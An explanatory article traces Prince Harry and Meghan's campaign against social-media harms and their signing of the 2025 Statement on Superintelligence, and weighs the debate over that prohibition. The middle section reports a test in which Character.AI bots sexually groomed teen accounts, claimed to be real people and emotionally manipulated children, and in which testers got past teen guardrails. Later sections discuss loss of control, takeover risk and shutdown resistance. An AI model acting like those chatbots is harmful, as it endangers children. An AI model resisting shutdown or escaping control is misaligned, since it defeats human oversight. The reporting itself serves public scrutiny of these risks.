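# Prince Harry and Meghan: from social-media harms to the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence

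## The couple's online-safety work and how AI entered it

Prince Harry, Duke of Sussex, is the younger son of King Charles III. He and his wife Meghan, Duchess of Sussex, left official royal duties in January 2020 and live in California. On 22 October 2025, both signed the Statement on Superintelligence. In it, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a US nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The term refers to AI, not yet built, that would significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The couple's names drew notice because neither of them works in AI and their best-known work on technology was a campaign about children and social media.

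### Listening sessions and a network for parents

The couple ran the campaign through the Archewell Foundation, the nonprofit they launched in 2020, now called Archewell Philanthropies. The work began in 2020, when they started consulting Stanford University experts on how social media affects young people, according to Archewell's website as quoted in Geo News' *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle issue blunt warning to parents*.

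Between October 2022 and October 2023, the Archewell Foundation held 15 "Insight Sessions", which were structured discussions with small groups. Nine were with people aged 13 to 24 and six were with parents, and the 118 participants came from seven countries. Jiore Craig, a public-opinion researcher who advises the foundation, wrote up the results in its first Insight Report (2023) and warned that the sample was too small to represent young people or parents in general. The way Archewell found the parents limits the findings at least as much as the small sample does. Many came through ParentsTogether, a US parents' advocacy group, or the Social Media Victims Law Center, which brings product-liability claims against social media companies. The parents in four of the six sessions were already focused on holding the companies to account. Their stories are good evidence of what affected families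 went through and want, but not of how common such harm is.

The young participants had more mixed views. Craig's team asked them whether social media would be safe for an alien to take home to its planet, and 89% said no. Yet many of them relied on it to learn, to earn money or to find people like themselves. Their top worry was the future in general, and they thought social media made that worry worse but was not its main cause. They disliked mandatory parental controls and crackdowns on anonymous accounts. Craig ended by recommending safer design, education, laws that set safety standards, and help for parents. She assumed social media would stay and hoped it would remain a place for self-expression. So in 2023 Archewell wanted companies to redesign their products and governments to regulate them, but it did not ask anyone to stop making them.

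The Parents' Network, a free and private support community for families whose children were harmed through social media, followed in August 2024. According to the network's page on the Archewell Foundation site, many members have lost a child, while others have children who survived a near-fatal episode or who live with cyberbullying, sexual exploitation, eating disorders or depression. Members meet in parent-led groups and learning sessions, and those who want to campaign get training in telling their stories to legislators. The site also offers parents guides to Instagram, Snapchat and TikTok as a stopgap until the platforms change.

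Archewell registered the network as a commitment with the Clinton Global Initiative (CGI), an annual New York meeting of philanthropists and officials, at an estimated value of $6 million over two years. The Clinton Foundation's entry, *No Child Lost to Social Media*, lists three American partners: Accountable Tech, the Center for Applied Research Solutions and The Dinner Party Labs. The British partner is the 5Rights Foundation, a children's digital-rights charity. Its *Supporting families globally* describes how a group of bereaved families had already campaigned for the provisions in the UK Online Safety Act that let families and coroners obtain a dead child's data from technology companies.

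### The 2024 speech, and the evidence for its premise

Harry set out the argument behind the couple's online-safety work in an 11-minute address at CGI on 24 September 2024. He blamed online platforms for an "epidemic" of anxiety, depression and social isolation among the young and, in the worst cases, for deaths. Platforms are built to create addiction, he said, and they keep young people scrolling through material no child should see, so their apparent choice to stay online "is not free will". He said the spread of unreliable information made matters worse.

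Harry held the leaders of the companies responsible. Gamboa and Grantham-Philips (2024), in *Prince Harry says harms of social media have created an 'epidemic'*, report that he compared founding a company to having a child, since in both cases the duty continues after the birth. He argued that any other business would put its resources into fixing the fault, while these companies give parents tips for coping with it. He made his most direct request to shareholders, urging them to demand change. He also hoped that governments might reach the first global agreement on child safety online at a ministerial conference on violence against children, due in Bogotá that November. Elston (2024), in *Harry warns ‘our kids can’t wait’ in call for change*, reports that he showed the audience the photograph of his own children on his phone's lock screen, then filled the large screen behind him with lock-screen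 pictures of children who had died.

That device became the Lost Screen Memorial, which the couple unveiled in New York in April 2025. It consisted of 50 smartphone-shaped lightboxes, each showing a child's picture on its lock screen. HuffPost's *Prince Harry And Meghan Markle’s New Project Has An Urgent Warning* notes that the children's parents all belonged to the network. The public could visit for 24 hours. Elston and Landi's *Harry and Meghan unveil memorial to young people who lost lives* quotes Harry telling the BBC that "enough is not being done". In February 2026, Archewell took the memorial to Los Angeles and set it up down the street from the courthouse where families were suing the large social media companies, according to the Office of the Duke and Duchess of Sussex's *Big Tech on Trial* (2026).

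On 13 January 2025 the couple published an open letter asking Meta to reverse its decision to replace fact-checkers on Facebook and Instagram with "community notes", corrections that approved users write. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, had announced the change six days earlier, arguing that fact-checkers had made too many mistakes and that the result was censorship. *Prince Harry and Meghan Markle call for Meta to reverse its decision* (Lake, 2025) quotes the couple's view that "ego or profit, likely both" lay behind the change, and that it would let abuse silence whole communities. The letter had little to do with children or addictive design, but the couple were again blaming a few executives who make decisions for billions of people and answer to almost nobody.

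Archewell's commitment with CGI relies partly on a finding that American teenagers who spend more than three hours a day on social media have twice the risk of poor mental health, including symptoms of depression and anxiety. This correlation doesn't establish that social media causes the harm, because unhappy teenagers may simply spend more time online. Telling the two explanations apart takes experiments, or studies that follow the same children over time. The Clinton Foundation entry nonetheless states that social media and online habits played "a fundamental role" in mental illness and suicide among the young. Participants in the Archewell Foundation's own sessions described a milder effect, saying that social media aggravated their anxieties but wasn't the main cause. Researchers can also learn little from an average over thousands of children about the one whom a drug dealer reached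 through an app, and the network's parents mostly describe cases of that kind. Harry's claim that particular features have hurt particular children is therefore better supported than his claim that social media has caused an epidemic.

### From generative AI to chatbots

Archewell's material mentioned AI before Harry said anything prominent about it. In the 2023 Insight Report, Craig observed that generative AI, which produces text and images, was putting more pressure on efforts to hold technology companies accountable. She listed explainers on generative AI among the resources parents needed, and young participants broadly supported labels for AI-generated content. The report is about social media and mentions AI only in passing, but it already treats AI as the next product from the same industry under the same weak rules.

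Harry's first widely reported remark about AI came in mid-August 2024, on a panel at EAN University in Bogotá with Meghan and Colombia's vice president, Francia Márquez. "AI is scary and I think a lot of people are scared and uncertain," he said, and Reuters headlined its report *Prince Harry urges caution on AI at start of trip to Colombia*. He proposed nothing, and went on to say that one of his biggest worries was that social media, as long as it stayed the way it was, would keep people divided and arguing over misinterpreted information. In press accounts of his speech at the Clinton Global Initiative about six weeks later, he talks about social media throughout and does not mention AI.

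Project Healthy Minds, a nonprofit that helps people find mental health care, named the couple Humanitarians of the Year at a gala in New York on 9 October 2025, thirteen days before the Statement came out. The Associated Press' *Prince Harry and Meghan invite families to join their push* (2025) reports that they urged parents to stand up to social media companies amid an "explosion of unregulated artificial intelligence". Meghan said parents hoped to separate technology's benefits from its dangers, but that this was fast becoming impossible. The couple also announced that the Parents' Network would partner with ParentsTogether, which had helped recruit parents for the listening sessions two years before. According to Marie Claire, the two organisations would work in particular on harms from AI.

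The couple's reported remarks about AI that night all concerned products that children were already using. Their main evidence was a test of companion chatbots, which are AI programs designed to converse as a friend, partner or fictional character.

### The Character.AI test

ParentsTogether Action and the Heat Initiative, another child-safety group, ran the test on Character.AI, an app where users create and publish characters for others to talk to. ParentsTogether Action's *Darling, Please Come Back Soon* describes the method. Adult researchers invented five children aged 12 to 15, opened accounts for them as minors, and picked ten popular characters for each child, 50 in all. They talked to every character for 15 minutes and revealed the child's age within the first five. They then dropped the characters that gave only perfunctory or repetitive replies and held longer conversations with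 the other 26. In total, they spent about 50 hours in conversation and logged 669 harmful interactions.

| Category | Logged | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Grooming and sexual exploitation | 296 | Adult characters told children to hide a romance from their parents |
| Emotional manipulation and addiction | 173 | Bots insisted that they were real people, or felt abandoned when the child left |
| Violence, harm to self and harm to others | 98 | A bot suggested robbing people at knifepoint |
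| Mental health risks | 58 | A bot explained how to hide from parents that a child had stopped taking medication |
| Racism and hate speech | 44 | Bots responded with sympathy to racist or misogynist ideas |

The categories add up to 669 harmful interactions. Over fifty hours, or 3,000 minutes, that is about one every four and a half minutes, so the "every five minutes" that the couple cited at the gala slightly understates the rate.

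The researchers calculated the rate by counting each harmful reply separately, so a single flirtatious scene of ten replies would count as ten. First conversations with all 50 characters took only twelve and a half hours, so roughly three quarters of the time went to the 26 that had proved the most forthcoming. In some conversations, the adults raised sensitive subjects themselves to see how the bot would respond. The researchers didn't compare the results with a rival chatbot, adult accounts or real teenagers' chats. The test therefore can't show how often an ordinary 14-year-old would meet such replies, whether Character.AI was worse than its competitors, or how the replies affect a child who reads them.

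ParentsTogether Action's transcripts show that a Character.AI account registered to a minor, whose user had stated a child's age in the chat, could get sexual role-play from an adult character months after the company had announced new protections for teenagers. A handful of transcripts is enough to prove this, and that may be enough for a safety campaign. ParentsTogether Action is an advocacy group with a conclusion to promote, but it published the full conversations, so anyone can check them. Earlier in 2025, Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates media for families, had run tests with Stanford psychiatrists and reached a similar result. Its *AI Companions Decoded* lists Character.AI's guardrails for teenagers among those that testers got around easily.

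At the gala Harry distinguished this from social media. He said that no third party had created the content, and Newsday quoted him as saying that these were "the companies' own chatbots working to advance their own depraved internal policies". He was partly right about Character.AI. Newser's *AI Celeb Chatbots Engaged in Risky Chats With Teens* (2025) points out that ordinary users had made the celebrity characters in the test. But the user supplies only a name and a personality, and the company's software writes every reply, so it is much harder to blame a stranger for the words than with an Instagram post. The phrase about internal policies fits Meta better. Earlier that year Reuters had obtained Meta documents suggesting that company guidelines allowed its chatbot to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta called the examples inaccurate and said it had removed them.

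### What became of Character.AI

The company did not dispute the transcripts. Jerry Ruoti, its head of trust and safety, said that such testing "does not mirror typical user behavior" but accepted a responsibility to make the platform safer, according to Futurism. His point about typical behavior is a fair one about the rate, but it is not a defence of the replies themselves.

On 29 October 2025, a week after the Statement, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November and begin checking users' ages. The study probably added to the pressure, but nothing shows that it was decisive. The company cited questions from regulators, and it also faced several lawsuits, at least one of them over a teenager's suicide. *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (Nolan, 2025) quotes Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several of the families,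 who called the ban a "good first step" but objected that it did not change the design features that make people, including adults, emotionally dependent on the bots. Harry had made much the same complaint about social media at CGI.

Character.AI settled several of the lawsuits in 2026 and filed for bankruptcy on 12 October of that year, blaming "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" (*An Update on Character.ai*, 2026). The sale then led to a new dispute over children's data. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that 42 state attorneys general moved to block the sale. According to the attorneys general, more than 21 million American accounts had stored chats, and 2.1 million of those accounts belonged to minors.

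A newly formed company called Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, backed by the New York investment firm Octave Advisors, won the auction for the app with a bid of more than $32 million. Disney agreed to pay $20 million for a licence to some of the technology and certain other assets. The buyer intends to keep the service running. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), Character.ai promised not to transfer the accounts or data of users under 18 to the buyer. A Delaware bankruptcy court has set hearings on the sale for 7 and 8 December 2026.

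## What the Statement says and what Harry added

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* concerns a technology nobody has built, unlike the chatbots that Harry and Meghan criticised at the October 2025 gala. In its core 30-word sentence, which follows a short preamble, the signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". They set two conditions for lifting it: scientists must broadly agree that developers will build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and there must be "strong public buy-in".

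### What the prohibition covers

The signatories want to stop the development of superintelligence, not only its sale. A ban on sales would still let a company build the system and use it in-house, and FLI thinks the danger starts at that point. "After we develop superintelligence, the machines are going to be in charge," Anthony Aguirre, then FLI's executive director, told TIME.

The proposed prohibition would leave ordinary AI legal. FLI opens the preamble with the hope that AI tools will bring health and prosperity. Its press release for the launch, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), presents the campaign as support for controllable tools that solve particular problems in health, energy and education. The release is dated 27 March 2026 on FLI's website, five months after the launch.

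The 30-word Statement does not define superintelligence. The definition usually given, AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", comes from the preamble. The press release defines it as AI "capable of outperforming all humans at most cognitive tasks", which is easier to meet because it drops "significantly" and replaces "essentially all" with "most". A system that narrowly beat the best people at two thirds of cognitive tasks and failed at the rest would meet the press release's definition but not the preamble's. TIME gives a third version from the organisers, a system that surpasses human performance on all useful tasks.

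"All humans" is ambiguous too. It could mean each person individually or humanity as a whole, which is how Nolan (2025) read it in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’ call on AI*. A machine could outthink every individual scientist and still fall short of all the world's laboratories combined, so Nolan's reading sets a much higher threshold. The difference hardly matters in a public appeal, but in a law it would decide which projects were illegal.

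A developer also may not know in advance how capable a new system will be. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who signed the Statement, addresses this by reading the prohibition as a ban on any step that has a substantial chance of directly creating superintelligence. This reading is sensible, but someone would still have to estimate that chance.

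In the preamble, FLI lists the concerns behind the call: people could become economically obsolete and powerless, they could lose freedom, civil liberties, dignity and control, national security could suffer, and humanity could even die out. The list does not include children's safety, addictive design or mental health, which are the subjects of the couple's campaign.

### The two conditions and the missing enforcer

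Both conditions have to hold before anyone lifts the prohibition. Even then, nobody would have to lift it, since the wording is "not lifted before", and the prohibition has no expiry date.

The first condition depends on what scientists believe, but FLI's press release paraphrases it as a prohibition until the technology "is reliably safe and controllable", which depends on the technology itself. One could be met without the other, because scientists can agree and be wrong, or a safe design can exist before most of them accept it. FLI did not specify which scientists count, how many of them make a consensus or who would declare one. The signatories also differ on how safe a superintelligence must be. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most influential AI researchers, wrote in the release that science must find out how to design systems "fundamentally incapable of harming people". Mowshowitz doubts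 that anyone can ever prove a superintelligence safe, and would accept a very low risk.

Public buy-in is even vaguer. It could mean a referendum, a vote in a legislature or several favorable opinion polls, and FLI did not say which country's public it meant. The poll it released with the Statement covered only American adults, though a superintelligence built anywhere could affect everyone.

The sentence is also not addressed to anyone in particular. Nolan read it as a call on AI companies to halt, but companies can only stop their own work, and a prohibition normally needs a law. The organisers wanted governments to act. Aguirre told TIME that regulation was necessary for meaningful change, and *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak* (O'Brien, 2025) quotes Max Tegmark, then FLI's president, as hoping for a point at which "the U.S. government just steps in".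 An American law would not bind the Chinese companies that Aguirre described as competing in the same race.

Dean Ball, an AI policy writer, objected mainly to this gap. In Mowshowitz's account, Ball argued that any worked-out version of the policy would be much less pleasant to sign, because somebody would build superintelligence soon after it became possible unless there was global coordination, which might give a single world body almost unchecked power. Tegmark replied that people had rightly called for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour", and Ball answered that child labour laws are far easier to put into practice. Campaigners do often agree on a goal before drafting the rules, as Tegmark suggested, but regulators would have to recognise a superintelligence before it existed, whereas an inspector can see a child at work in a factory. Daniel Kokotajlo,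 a former OpenAI researcher who signed, conceded that the Statement was "not an actual detailed policy proposal".

FLI and its allies supplied some of the detail five months later in *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), whose backers include trade unions and religious groups. The version on the campaign page *Say No To Reckless AI* repeats the prohibition with both conditions. It also calls for independent review before anyone develops highly autonomous systems that may be hard to control, and it rules out designs that let AI copy itself, improve itself autonomously or resist shutdown. Inspectors could test for some of those abilities, but the clause on superintelligence still gives no way to measure consensus or buy-in.

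### Is it a ban?

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, signed the Statement and described it as a demand for proper safeguards, since the people developing the technology themselves see a substantial risk that it will wipe out humanity. He said it was not "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". On this reading, superintelligence would be treated like a new medicine, which a company may not sell until it has given regulators evidence of safety.

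The comparison fits the first condition fairly well but not the second, since a drug company doesn't need to win over the public before approval. Drug regulators also tell companies what evidence to submit, while superintelligence has no regulator and no list of required evidence. Until someone created both, the prohibition would work as a plain ban, and Tegmark said in the same press release that "experts want to ban it".

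The Statement's conditions bothered Ball. He wrote that he would have kept quiet about a statement that humanity should never build superintelligence, but he did not understand how existing research could go on under a rule of "until proven safe". Kokotajlo was surprised, because he had thought the drafters meant the conditions as a concession to people like Ball.

### From a six-month pause to an open-ended prohibition

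FLI had been much more specific in March 2023. Its open letter, reproduced in Stein-Perlman's *FLI open letter* (2023), called on all AI labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI* (2023) explain that the pause would not have affected other AI research or products already on the market. None of the major AI companies heeded the letter, O'Brien reports, and Elon Musk, its most prominent signatory, was quietly founding his own AI company at the time.

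The pause letter had an addressee, a minimum duration and a threshold tied to an existing product. FLI dropped all three in the 2025 Statement, so companies would have less to do immediately but could face a much longer restriction. Mowshowitz places the Statement between the pause letter and a one-sentence declaration from May 2023 that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The declaration called for no particular policy, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed it.

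How much the new prohibition would restrict depends on how close superintelligence is. Mowshowitz points out that critics who expect it to be many years away should expect the prohibition to change little until then. Aguirre thought it could come sooner, and TIME reported that the organisers believed it could arrive in as little as one to two years. In that case, the prohibition would soon affect the leading companies' main projects.

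### Why the text is short and the list is mixed

The organisers kept the text minimal to attract a broad range of signatories, according to TIME. In the preamble, FLI says it aims to create "common knowledge" of opposition to a rush, meaning that people who oppose it know that many others do too. Aguirre told TIME that "the beliefs are already there" but that people did not feel free to voice them. In *Prince Harry, Steve Wozniak and Steve Bannon sign petition to prohibit AI* (Combs, 2025), Tegmark said companies were still racing only because "nobody is speaking out against it".

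Tegmark told O'Brien that he had written to the chief executives of all the major American AI developers without expecting them to sign. He sympathised with them, because each feels an irresistible pressure to keep going so as not to be overtaken by a competitor. He wanted to "stigmatize the race to superintelligence" so thoroughly that the government would intervene.

FLI also needed signatories from outside AI research. It had Bengio, Russell and the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, but also Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck from the American right and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. O'Brien describes the two conservatives as part of an attempt to reach Donald Trump's supporters while Trump's staff were trying to reduce limits on AI. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* singles out Johnnie Moore, an evangelical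 leader who was an early adviser to Trump. (Transformer's publisher receives donations from FLI.) In Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for Ban on AI Superintelligence* (2025), Tegmark was glad that the concern was "getting out of the nerd bubble". Harry and Meghan would have suited this plan because they could reach people who had never read an open letter about AI.

The Statement is short enough that signatories can understand it differently. Another signatory, the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, wrote that by "Superintelligence" big technology companies mean AI that imitates humans, grooms children and makes fortunes from advertising. That is a fair description of some chatbots and feeds, but it is very different from the definition in the preamble. The list of signatories is therefore good evidence that people from opposed camps dislike where the companies are heading, but weaker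 evidence that they agree on what to prohibit.

### Recruiting and counting the signatories

More than 700 people had signed by the time of the launch, according to AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025), so FLI must have collected those names beforehand. Its list of open letters dates the Statement 22 September 2025, a month before publication. That date would fit a private round of invitations, but it may be an error. Tegmark told Bloomberg that he was in touch with David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, who did not sign. The launch-day reports do not record who approached Harry and Meghan, or whether the couple approached FLI.

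The public then signed the Statement. The Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* reports more than 15,000 signatures on the first day and "almost 65,000" by the end of October, although its title puts the total above 65,000.

Later totals conflict. The counter on the Statement's own website shows 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō, while the Future of Life Institute (FLI) lists 134,015 for the Statement on its page of open letters. Neither count is dated, but the FLI page also includes a declaration from March 2026, so its figure must be from that month or later. The lower figure is close to the October total and may be older. In the forum post *Statement on Superintelligence*, plex (2025) suggested that Ekō checked its signatures less strictly. FLI says that it confirms email addresses,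 filters out spam and duplicates, and has a member of staff review the names it publishes. It says it marks names as verified only if it has also contacted the person directly or found a public declaration.

In its press release, FLI called the couple "digital safety advocates", a description based on their earlier campaign rather than their titles. The summary at the top of the release names ten signatories but mentions neither Harry nor Meghan, and FLI's October newsletter also leaves them out of its examples. News editors, however, repeatedly put Harry first in their headlines.

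### Harry's note and Meghan's signature

Harry sent a personal note with his signature. It is three sentences long and mentions neither superintelligence nor a prohibition.

"The future of AI should serve humanity, not replace it," Harry began. Replacement includes economic obsolescence, the first risk in the preamble, and at the extreme, extinction. Most AI companies could agree with a sentence this broad. Aguirre drew a similar contrast in the press release, criticising AI "designed to replace people".

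In the second sentence Harry wrote that he believed "the true test of progress" would be "not how fast we move, but how wisely we steer". This argument against racing fits Tegmark's complaint about companies that cannot risk slowing down. But steering implies continued movement, which fits poorly with a prohibition. FLI also describes its mission as steering technology towards benefiting life. The institute may have helped with the wording, or Harry may have picked a common metaphor.

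He ended with "There is no second chance." Of the three sentences, this one best explains why someone would prohibit a technology instead of regulating it. Governments and companies can still redesign social media after it has harmed people. If a superintelligence escaped human control, there might be nobody left who could correct the mistake. Harry did not make that argument explicitly, and it is unclear whether he had human extinction or something less drastic in mind, but his sentence implies that some mistakes with AI would be permanent.

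FLI's press release contains the note twice. The shorter version omits the last sentence and the words "I believe", so it reads as general advice to be careful. O'Brien quoted the full version on launch day, which means the warning was not added later.

Meghan also signed the 30-word sentence but does not appear to have published any comment of her own. FLI's release included remarks from about a dozen signatories, but none from her, and the launch-day reports quote Harry but not her. He wrote "I believe" rather than "we believe", so we can't infer her reasons from his note.

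## How the press, the public and politicians responded

### One news story, several headlines

The Associated Press sent out a single report on the Statement, by its technology writer Matt O'Brien, and editors chose the headlines. Broadband Breakfast's *Prince Harry, Meghan Join Call for Ban on Development of AI 'Superintelligence'* kept AP's headline, which named only the couple. Fortune's headline also named Steve Bannon and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and added "before it destroys the world". CBS News' *Many big names in group of unlikely allies seeking ban* named the couple in its first sentence but not in its headline. An Irish site ran the story as *Harry and Meghan join call for ban on development of AI ‘superintelligence’* and cut Bannon's name from the opening, which mentioned only "US conservative commentators".

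Newsrooms that wrote their own reports mostly led with the same names. At least five headlines on the Statement paired Bannon with Harry or Meghan, including Gizmodo's *Prince Harry and Steve Bannon Join Forces Against Superintelligence Development*. Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025) named nobody in its headline but pictured Harry with Bannon and the musician will.i.am. Beyond the headlines, the coverage was less about the couple. The table compares six reports, including Engadget's *Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and 800 others want a ban* and Donaldson's *Prince Harry warns 'no second chance' in new open letter* (2025), from the British channel GB News.

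| Report | Named in the headline | Paragraphs mentioning the couple | First mention of Bannon |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien (AP, in Fortune) | Harry, Meghan, Bannon, Wozniak | 3 of 20 | Headline |
| Bloomberg | Harry, Geoffrey Hinton | 1 of 8 | First paragraph |
| Gizmodo | Harry, Bannon | 1 of 16 | Headline |
| Engadget | Wozniak, Harry | 1 of 6 | Second paragraph |
| Transformer | Meghan, Bannon, the Pope's AI adviser | 1 of 8 | Headline |
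| Donaldson (GB News) | Harry, Meghan | 12 of 20 | Eighth paragraph |

The first five reports used the couple to attract readers, then focused on the Statement, the other signatories and the companies. Gizmodo mentioned the couple in one clause, and CyberScoop, a trade site for the cybersecurity industry, also named them only in passing.

GB News covered the Statement as royal news. Donaldson presented it as Harry's own warning and wrote the last nine paragraphs about the October gala and an essay by the Princess of Wales on technology and human connection. He quoted the Statement's 30-word sentence and part of its preamble, but named no AI researcher and did not mention the poll FLI released with the Statement.

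The royal-watching blog Celebitchy quoted AP at length in an opinion piece. The blogger approved of the couple signing and connected it with the Parents' Network, but thought the signatories wanted companies "to simply pause for a moment" and consider adding guardrails. The Statement's call for an open-ended prohibition goes much further. The couple's fame brought the Statement to people who don't follow AI policy, and at least some of them misunderstood it.

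FLI's Max Tegmark was pleased with the wider audience. He told O'Brien that earlier arguments had been "mostly the nerds versus the nerds", but now "the criticism has gone very mainstream". The headlines support his claim that the criticism had reached the mainstream, but they can't show how many people it persuaded.

### Objections and replies

Harry and Meghan have no expertise in AI, and neither do most of the other famous signatories. Dean Ball, a policy writer who had helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and had attacked the Statement online, made a more pointed version of this complaint when he debated Tegmark on a podcast. In the transcript published by Shapira, *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, he predicted that many signatories had "a much more nebulous set of concerns" than Tegmark's specific fear of losing control. He worried that if such a coalition gained real power,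 a regulator staffed by people with many different grievances might block a useful model because it threatened jobs.

Tegmark agreed that people had signed for many reasons, but he didn't think they needed a common reason to oppose the same thing. Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, saw loss of control as a threat to national security, while religious leaders thought superintelligence would harm human dignity.

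The best reply to the complaint about expertise is that the Statement has two conditions. Scientists have to judge whether superintelligence would be safe, but anyone can have a say on whether the public wants it. FLI's Anthony Aguirre told NBC News, in a remark quoted by Engadget, that "no one's really asked almost anybody else, 'Is this what we want?'" On safety, the Statement relies on signatories such as Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. A guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, argues that the scientists who warn of extinction are "neither outsiders nor doom mongers". The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* points out that critics used to dismiss such warnings for lacking mainstream scientific and public support, which is harder to do with a list this broad.

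O'Brien suggested that worries about superintelligence might feed the industry's hype. He wrote that companies pursuing it sometimes exaggerate what their products can do, which makes them easier to sell. He cited an OpenAI researcher who claimed ChatGPT had solved open mathematical problems when it had only found existing answers online. Engadget was also sceptical, citing a "lack of recent breakthroughs". Tegmark conceded that much was overhyped but said AI had advanced faster over four years than most people predicted.

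He was right about the pace. The LessWrong writer djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results, in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), and the Riemann hypothesis was proved with AI in November 2026. Companies may still exaggerate, but O'Brien's example no longer supports doubts about what the technology can do. Ball had told Tegmark that AI would probably largely solve mathematics by about 2030 without becoming dangerous in the way Tegmark feared, so fast progress in mathematics doesn't settle their disagreement about risk.

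Others object that superintelligence draws attention from harms that already exist. AlgorithmWatch, which studies the social effects of automated systems, made this argument a month before the Statement in *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025). It takes long-term risks seriously but thinks that superintelligence gets "outsized attention" while existing models need urgent governance. Engadget contrasted the Statement with a letter from the month before, in which more than 200 researchers and officials called for "red lines" on AI. It described that letter as dealing with dangers that had already begun to appear.

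The objection has some force against FLI's text, whose preamble doesn't mention children's safety. It is weaker against the couple, who criticised companion chatbots that same month and kept campaigning about existing products. IBTimes UK's *Enabling Predators to Target Children* (2026) reports that in August 2026 they attacked Elon Musk's company for fighting a Minnesota law meant to protect young people from AI deepfakes. FLI has since taken up such harms too. In March 2026 it announced that Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, had directed state agencies to work with it on training for crisis counsellors and a form for reporting harm from AI companion apps.

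In the debate Ball also returned to his objection that nobody could turn the Statement into a workable law. He said any legal definition of superintelligence would probably ban systems people would want, such as one better than any human at coding and legal reasoning that posed no threat. He also argued that researchers would have to build at least large parts of a superintelligence to find out whether it was safe, and that if the law let only an approved group do so, that group would have a monopoly.

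Tegmark called the vagueness "not a bug, but a feature", repeating his argument that people can agree on a goal before anyone drafts the rules. He also described a law that would not need to define superintelligence. Each company would have to give independent experts a quantitative case that its system's harms were acceptably small, as drug companies do with clinical trials. He said a reactor builder must show that the risk of a meltdown is below one in 10,000 years. He also cited thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects, and wrongly said it had harmed more than 100,000 American babies. American regulators had kept the drug off the market, which supports his argument better than his own version does.

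Ball replied that this was a licensing system rather than a ban, and noted at the end that Tegmark had spent little time defending the Statement itself. The criticism is fair, because Tegmark's proposal, though more practical than the 30-word Statement, has no equivalent of its second condition, which would let the public refuse a superintelligence that experts considered safe. A commenter on the Mowshowitz post about the Statement doubted that any technology, "from fire to the printing press" to mobile phones, had ever met both conditions.

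Tegmark and Ball disagree largely because they estimate the danger differently. Tegmark put the chance of losing control above 90% if governments do nothing, while Ball put the chance of an AI takeover that kills large numbers of people at around 0.01%. Anyone who accepts Ball's figure will see little reason to pay for a new regulator.

Ball thought global coordination unlikely, and without it a rival country could go ahead alone. Tegmark saw two races with China. One is for economic and military dominance, which a country wins by building powerful tools it can control. The other, which he called a "suicide race", is to be first to release a superintelligence that nobody can control. He was confident that the Chinese Communist Party would never let a company build something that might overthrow it. In remarks quoted by Mowshowitz, Tristan Harris, a technology critic who signed the Statement,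 cited as a precedent Xi Jinping's request, at his last meeting with Joe Biden, to add an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command and control.

These replies work only if both governments believe they would lose control of a superintelligence. A leader who expected to keep control would see an enormous advantage in building one first. Ball feared tyranny more than losing to China, and he thought a licensing system could make tyranny more likely.

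### What the polls measured

FLI published its own poll three days before the Statement. The polling firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 American adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 points. FLI's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 73% supported "slow, heavily regulated" development and 12% opposed strong regulation, and that 64% wanted an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers could prove it safe.

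A second figure of 64% comes from a different question, about superhuman AI. Transformer explains that this figure combines the 30% who said nobody should ever develop such AI with the 34% who would allow it only after confirmation that people could control it and make it safe. The 34% gave an answer close to the Statement's first condition, and the 30% would go further than the Statement.

Respondents first read a description of the technology, which is reproduced in Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). It said superhuman AI would "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks", could outmanoeuvre human organisations and could design better versions of itself. It also mentioned "enormous benefits" and "extreme risks". Describing an unfamiliar technology is reasonable, but the answers reflect what people think after a short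 briefing, which may differ from what they thought beforehand.

In FLI's press release, Tegmark overstated the results by saying that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He counted everyone as opposed to a race except the 5% who said companies should develop it "as quickly as possible". But 16% of respondents supported development either at that speed or through normal business processes, so about 11% chose the normal route, which in practice means companies competing with one another. Bryson Gillette classed another 16% as ambiguous. The poll supports the weaker claim that nearly two thirds of Americans reject superhuman AI under present conditions.

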